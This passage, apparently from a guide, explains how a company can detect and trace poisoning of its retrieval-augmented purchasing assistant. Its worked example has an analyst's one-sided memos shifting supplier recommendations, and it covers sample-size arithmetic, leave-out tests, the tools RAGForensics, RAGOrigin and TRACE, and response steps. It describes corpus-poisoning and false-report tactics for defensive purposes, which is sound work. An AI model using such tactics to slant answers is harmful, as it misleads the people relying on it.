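Software can compare the retrieved passages first, because retrieval doesn't require the model to write anything. If a question retrieves the same five passages as the night before, with the same text, new documents can't explain a different answer, so the operator should check the model and its standing instructions. Running the questions against a frozen copy of the corpus would also show whether a new version of the model caused the shift.

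Each night's answers also need to be compared with those from six months earlier, because a recommendation can drift too slowly to stand out on any single night. Monitoring still can't detect a slant that existed before the monitoring began.

### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose B could supply many different parts, and the assistant recommends it in 50% of answers about them. The company wants to notice a rise to 65%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The usual approximation for the number of independent answers needed before the change, and again after it, is

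n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 ≈ 166

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 170, or 340 answers in total. A rise to 55% would take about 1,565 answers each time, while a rise to 80% would take only about 40.

Asking about one contract 170 times measures how the model answers that question from the same five passages, not how it treats supplier B in general. One new document in the top five could change all 170 answers at once. If the assistant returns a saved answer or always chooses its most probable wording, the answers may even be copies of one.

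A standard correction shows how much repetition costs:

effective number = n / ( 1 + (m − 1) × r )

where m is the number of answers per question and r is the correlation between answers to the same question. If the company asked 17 questions ten times each and r was 0.8, its 170 answers would be worth about 21 independent ones. Rewording a question helps little, because most versions will retrieve the same documents.

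Few companies have 170 separate questions about one supplier, but a company can learn something from fewer by comparing each answer with the earlier answer to the same question. Suppose it asks about 30 parts, and six recommendations change, all towards B. If the questions were unrelated and changes in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. The analyst's memos could affect several of these questions at once, though, so the true figure would be higher.

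Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, 250 nightly comparisons a year would produce about 12 by chance. A level of 0.1% would cut that to one every four years, but the number of answers needed would rise from 170 to about 370.

### Removing documents to find the cause

Once the operator has confirmed a shift, the simplest way to trace it is to remove documents from a copy of the corpus, ask the question again and compare the answers. The operator can remove one document, everything by one author, or everything from one upload batch, using the authors and dates in the provenance records.

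Repeating one question is the right method here because the operator only wants to know how these documents affect the answer to that question. Comparing about 40 answers generated with the documents and 40 without them would usually reveal a change from 80% to 50% in how often the assistant recommends B, as long as each answer is newly generated.

Removing one document at a time can miss a group of documents that jointly shift the recommendation. The table shows the results of the test for the thirteen documents in the earlier ranking.

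| Removed | What the model then receives | For B | For A | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Memos 1 to 4, timetable | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Any one of memos 1 to 4 | The other three, timetable, A's delivery record | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Memo 5 | Memos 1 to 4, timetable | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Memos 1, 3 and 5 | Memos 2 and 4, timetable, A's delivery record, defects in B's trial batch | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All five memos | Timetable, A's delivery record, defects in B's trial batch, B's price quotation, audit of A's quality | 2 | 2 | 1 |

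An operator who removed the memos one by one would see the same four-to-nothing balance each time and might conclude that none of them mattered. Removing everything by the analyst restores the original five passages. If the analyst had uploaded memos 1, 3 and 5 and a colleague had uploaded the other two, removing one author's memos at a time would still understate the effect, so the operator should also try removing all recent uploads on the subject.

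*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes the same problem in long visual documents. A common test of whether an answer depends on part of a page is to cover that part and see if the answer changes. But the answer can stay the same if the fact also appears elsewhere in the input.

Testing every combination would solve this, but thirteen documents have 8,191 possible combinations. Researchers often use Shapley values, which average the difference a document makes over every order in which the documents could be added. This would divide the credit among the memos instead of giving each one none. According to *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), the calculation is practical only for a few documents and assumes that they are independent, which is unrealistic when they all answer one question. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses a language model to score the sources,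 while some other methods repeatedly test smaller sets. This adds another model's judgement to the investigation. For a company with good provenance records, a test that removes documents by author or batch is easier to run and explain.

### Three tools for tracing poisoned texts

Researchers have built tools that automatically find the texts responsible for an answer. An operator considering one should first check whether it works only on answers known to be wrong. Delivery records can disprove a false claim that supplier A delivers 40% of orders late, but a recommendation to move to supplier B may be sensible even if the evidence behind it was one-sided.

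*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which starts from a question and a wrong answer a user has reported. It retrieves five texts and has a language model judge whether each one pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct. It sets aside the texts that do, retrieves again, and stops when it has found five that don't. Across three public collections and three kinds of attack, it classified 97.4 to 99.6% of texts correctly.

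If the manager reported "move to B" as the wrong answer, the same procedure could go badly wrong. Suppose the judging model correctly recognises which supplier each document favours. In three rounds, RAGForensics would set aside the analyst's five memos, but also two honest documents, A's delivery record and B's price quotation. The five remaining documents would be three for A and two neutral ones, with none for B, so the new answer would be slanted towards A.

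*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, which also takes a question and a wrong answer as input. It works in three steps.

1. It divides the ranked documents into groups of five and gives the model one group at a time. It stops once half of the groups it has tried no longer produce the wrong answer.
2. It gives each text in those groups three scores: its similarity to the question, how well it helps a second language model predict the question, and how probable it makes the wrong answer. It puts the scores on a common scale and averages them.
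3. It splits the texts into two clusters by average score and labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

On five public collections, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of honest texts and missed at most about 1% of poisoned ones. Removing the texts it identified cut the success rates of nine attacks from 69–100% to at most 1%. RAGOrigin still worked when the attacker had deleted every text containing the correct answer, as an insider with administrator rights might do. In the same study, RAGForensics missed 54–87% of poisoned texts on two collections when the attacks made the assistant refuse to answer. ContextCite, which estimates each passage's contribution by removing random combinations of passages, missed 24–36%, so a person also needs to check results obtained by leaving passages out.

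These figures apply to attacks with a wrong answer to trace. The third step always produces a higher-scoring cluster, even if every document is honest. RAGOrigin has a separate check for errors that don't come from poisoning. It asks the model the question without any documents and attributes the error to the model if the same wrong answer appears. In tests on public facts, this check correctly identified 97% of such errors. A model that wasn't trained on the company's contracts has no private information about A or B, so the check would usually trace the answer to the documents, including honest ones.

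Both tools also depend on honest reports. The RAGOrigin paper warns that someone could falsely report a good answer to get the documents behind it removed, and recommends that a person verify each case. For example, an employee who wanted B to win could report "stay with A" as an error to try to get the defect report removed.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detection method that works without a known wrong answer. TRACE looks for words that strongly influence the model's answer and recur across several retrieved passages. It then checks whether those words still have recurring influences behind them and, if so, raises an alert. It measures influence from the model's internal calculations, which a company that rents its model from a vendor usually can't access.

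At a balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms for 13% of clean questions. At those rates, if one question in 100 were under attack, only about 6% of alerts would be correct. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% across three models on 17 questions for which at least three honest passages supported the correct answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE can't distinguish honest agreement from a coordinated attack and isn't designed to catch a single poisoned document. They recommend it only for a first screening.

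| Method | Needs a known wrong answer? | Result for accurate memos favouring B |
|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | Yes | Probably flags honest documents for B as well |
| RAGOrigin | Yes | Has no reliable way to separate the memos from honest evidence for B |
| TRACE | No | May raise an alert, as it may when honest reports agree |
| Leave-out tracing | No, only a change to explain | Shows that the memos changed the answer, but not whether they should have |

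The company could use RAGOrigin to trace a false figure. Leave-out tracing is better for the one-sided memos because it doesn't require anyone to declare the recommendation wrong.

### When the evidence has really changed

Legitimate changes will probably cause most alarms. If B delivers a second batch without defects, or A raises its prices, the assistant should recommend B more often. An operator who treated every shift as an attack would keep old recommendations after the reasons for them no longer applied.

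A reviewer first establishes what new fact arrived and whether a source outside the author's control confirms it. An inspection report on B's second batch would explain the shift, but five memos restating last year's late deliveries would not, because the assistant already had that information.

The operator can also test whether the facts or the number of documents caused the change by replacing the five memos with one neutral note containing the same facts, making sure the model also receives the defect report, and asking the question again. If the assistant still recommends B, the evidence may well support that choice. If it returns to an even split, the memos probably had their effect by crowding out other documents. No published study has tested this method, so the manager should weigh the result but not rely on it alone.

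New models and revised instructions also cause false alarms. The operator should introduce them on a different night from any large batch of documents, or nobody will know which one changed the answers.

### Responding in order

If the operator finds a false document, or memos that have crowded out important evidence, the order of the response steps matters because some destroy information that others need.

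1. **Preserve the logs.** Someone outside purchasing copies the questions, answers, retrieved passages, model version, instructions and provenance records, along with the current index. After a rebuild, nobody could reproduce the original answer without them.
2. **Withdraw the documents.** The operator blocks the assistant from retrieving them but keeps the files. A false memo stays out until its author corrects it. An accurate memo can return once the evidence it displaced is also available to the model.
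3. **Rebuild the index and clear the caches.** Copilot briefly kept using deleted files in the experiments by RoyChowdhury and colleagues, so the operator should search for a distinctive sentence from each withdrawn document to confirm that it has gone.
4. **Find copies and derivatives.** Hashes identify exact copies, and embeddings help to find reworded ones. The logs show which answers used the documents, and the people who received those answers can say whether they pasted them into reports or meeting notes. A search for "40%" near A's name may find the rest.
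5. **Rerun the questions.** The operator asks the full set again, including questions about other suppliers, to check that the original shift has gone and that the removal hasn't created a new one.
6. **Reopen the decisions affected.** The operator tells everyone who received an affected answer what was wrong with it and gives them the missing evidence.

To illustrate the last step, suppose the logs show that 14 people received 31 answers based on the memos in June. Eleven people were only gathering background, two had drafted budgets that assumed B's price, and one, the purchasing manager, had recommended moving the contract. The manager should reconsider the decision in light of the defect report, and may still choose B. If the company has already signed with B, it could inspect the first deliveries more closely or keep A as a second source.

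### Influence on an answer does not show intent

Leave-out tracing measures how a document changed an answer. The result would be the same whether the analyst had a secret job offer, sincerely preferred B, or had lost a password to an outsider. Part of the effect also comes from the retriever, which the analyst doesn't control.

Honest experts can have just as much influence. Suppose again that one engineer wrote all three documents in A's favour. Without the analyst's memos in the corpus, removing the engineer's documents would change the balance from two for each supplier to three for B and none for A. If investigators ranked employees by influence, the engineer would appear near the top, and someone would come first even if every employee were honest.

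The company should therefore keep the technical inquiry separate from any disciplinary one. The technical report can refer to "documents from one account" until someone has checked the sign-in records for signs of a stolen password. The analyst should then see the evidence and have a chance to explain why they wrote five memos. The reason may be ordinary, such as a manager asking for a separate note on each part of the contract.

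Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as an undeclared payment, a figure the analyst knew to be false, or a hidden instruction to the model. Without such evidence, the company should correct the assistant and leave the analyst's personnel record unchanged. It should also not name the analyst in the notice to the 14 people.
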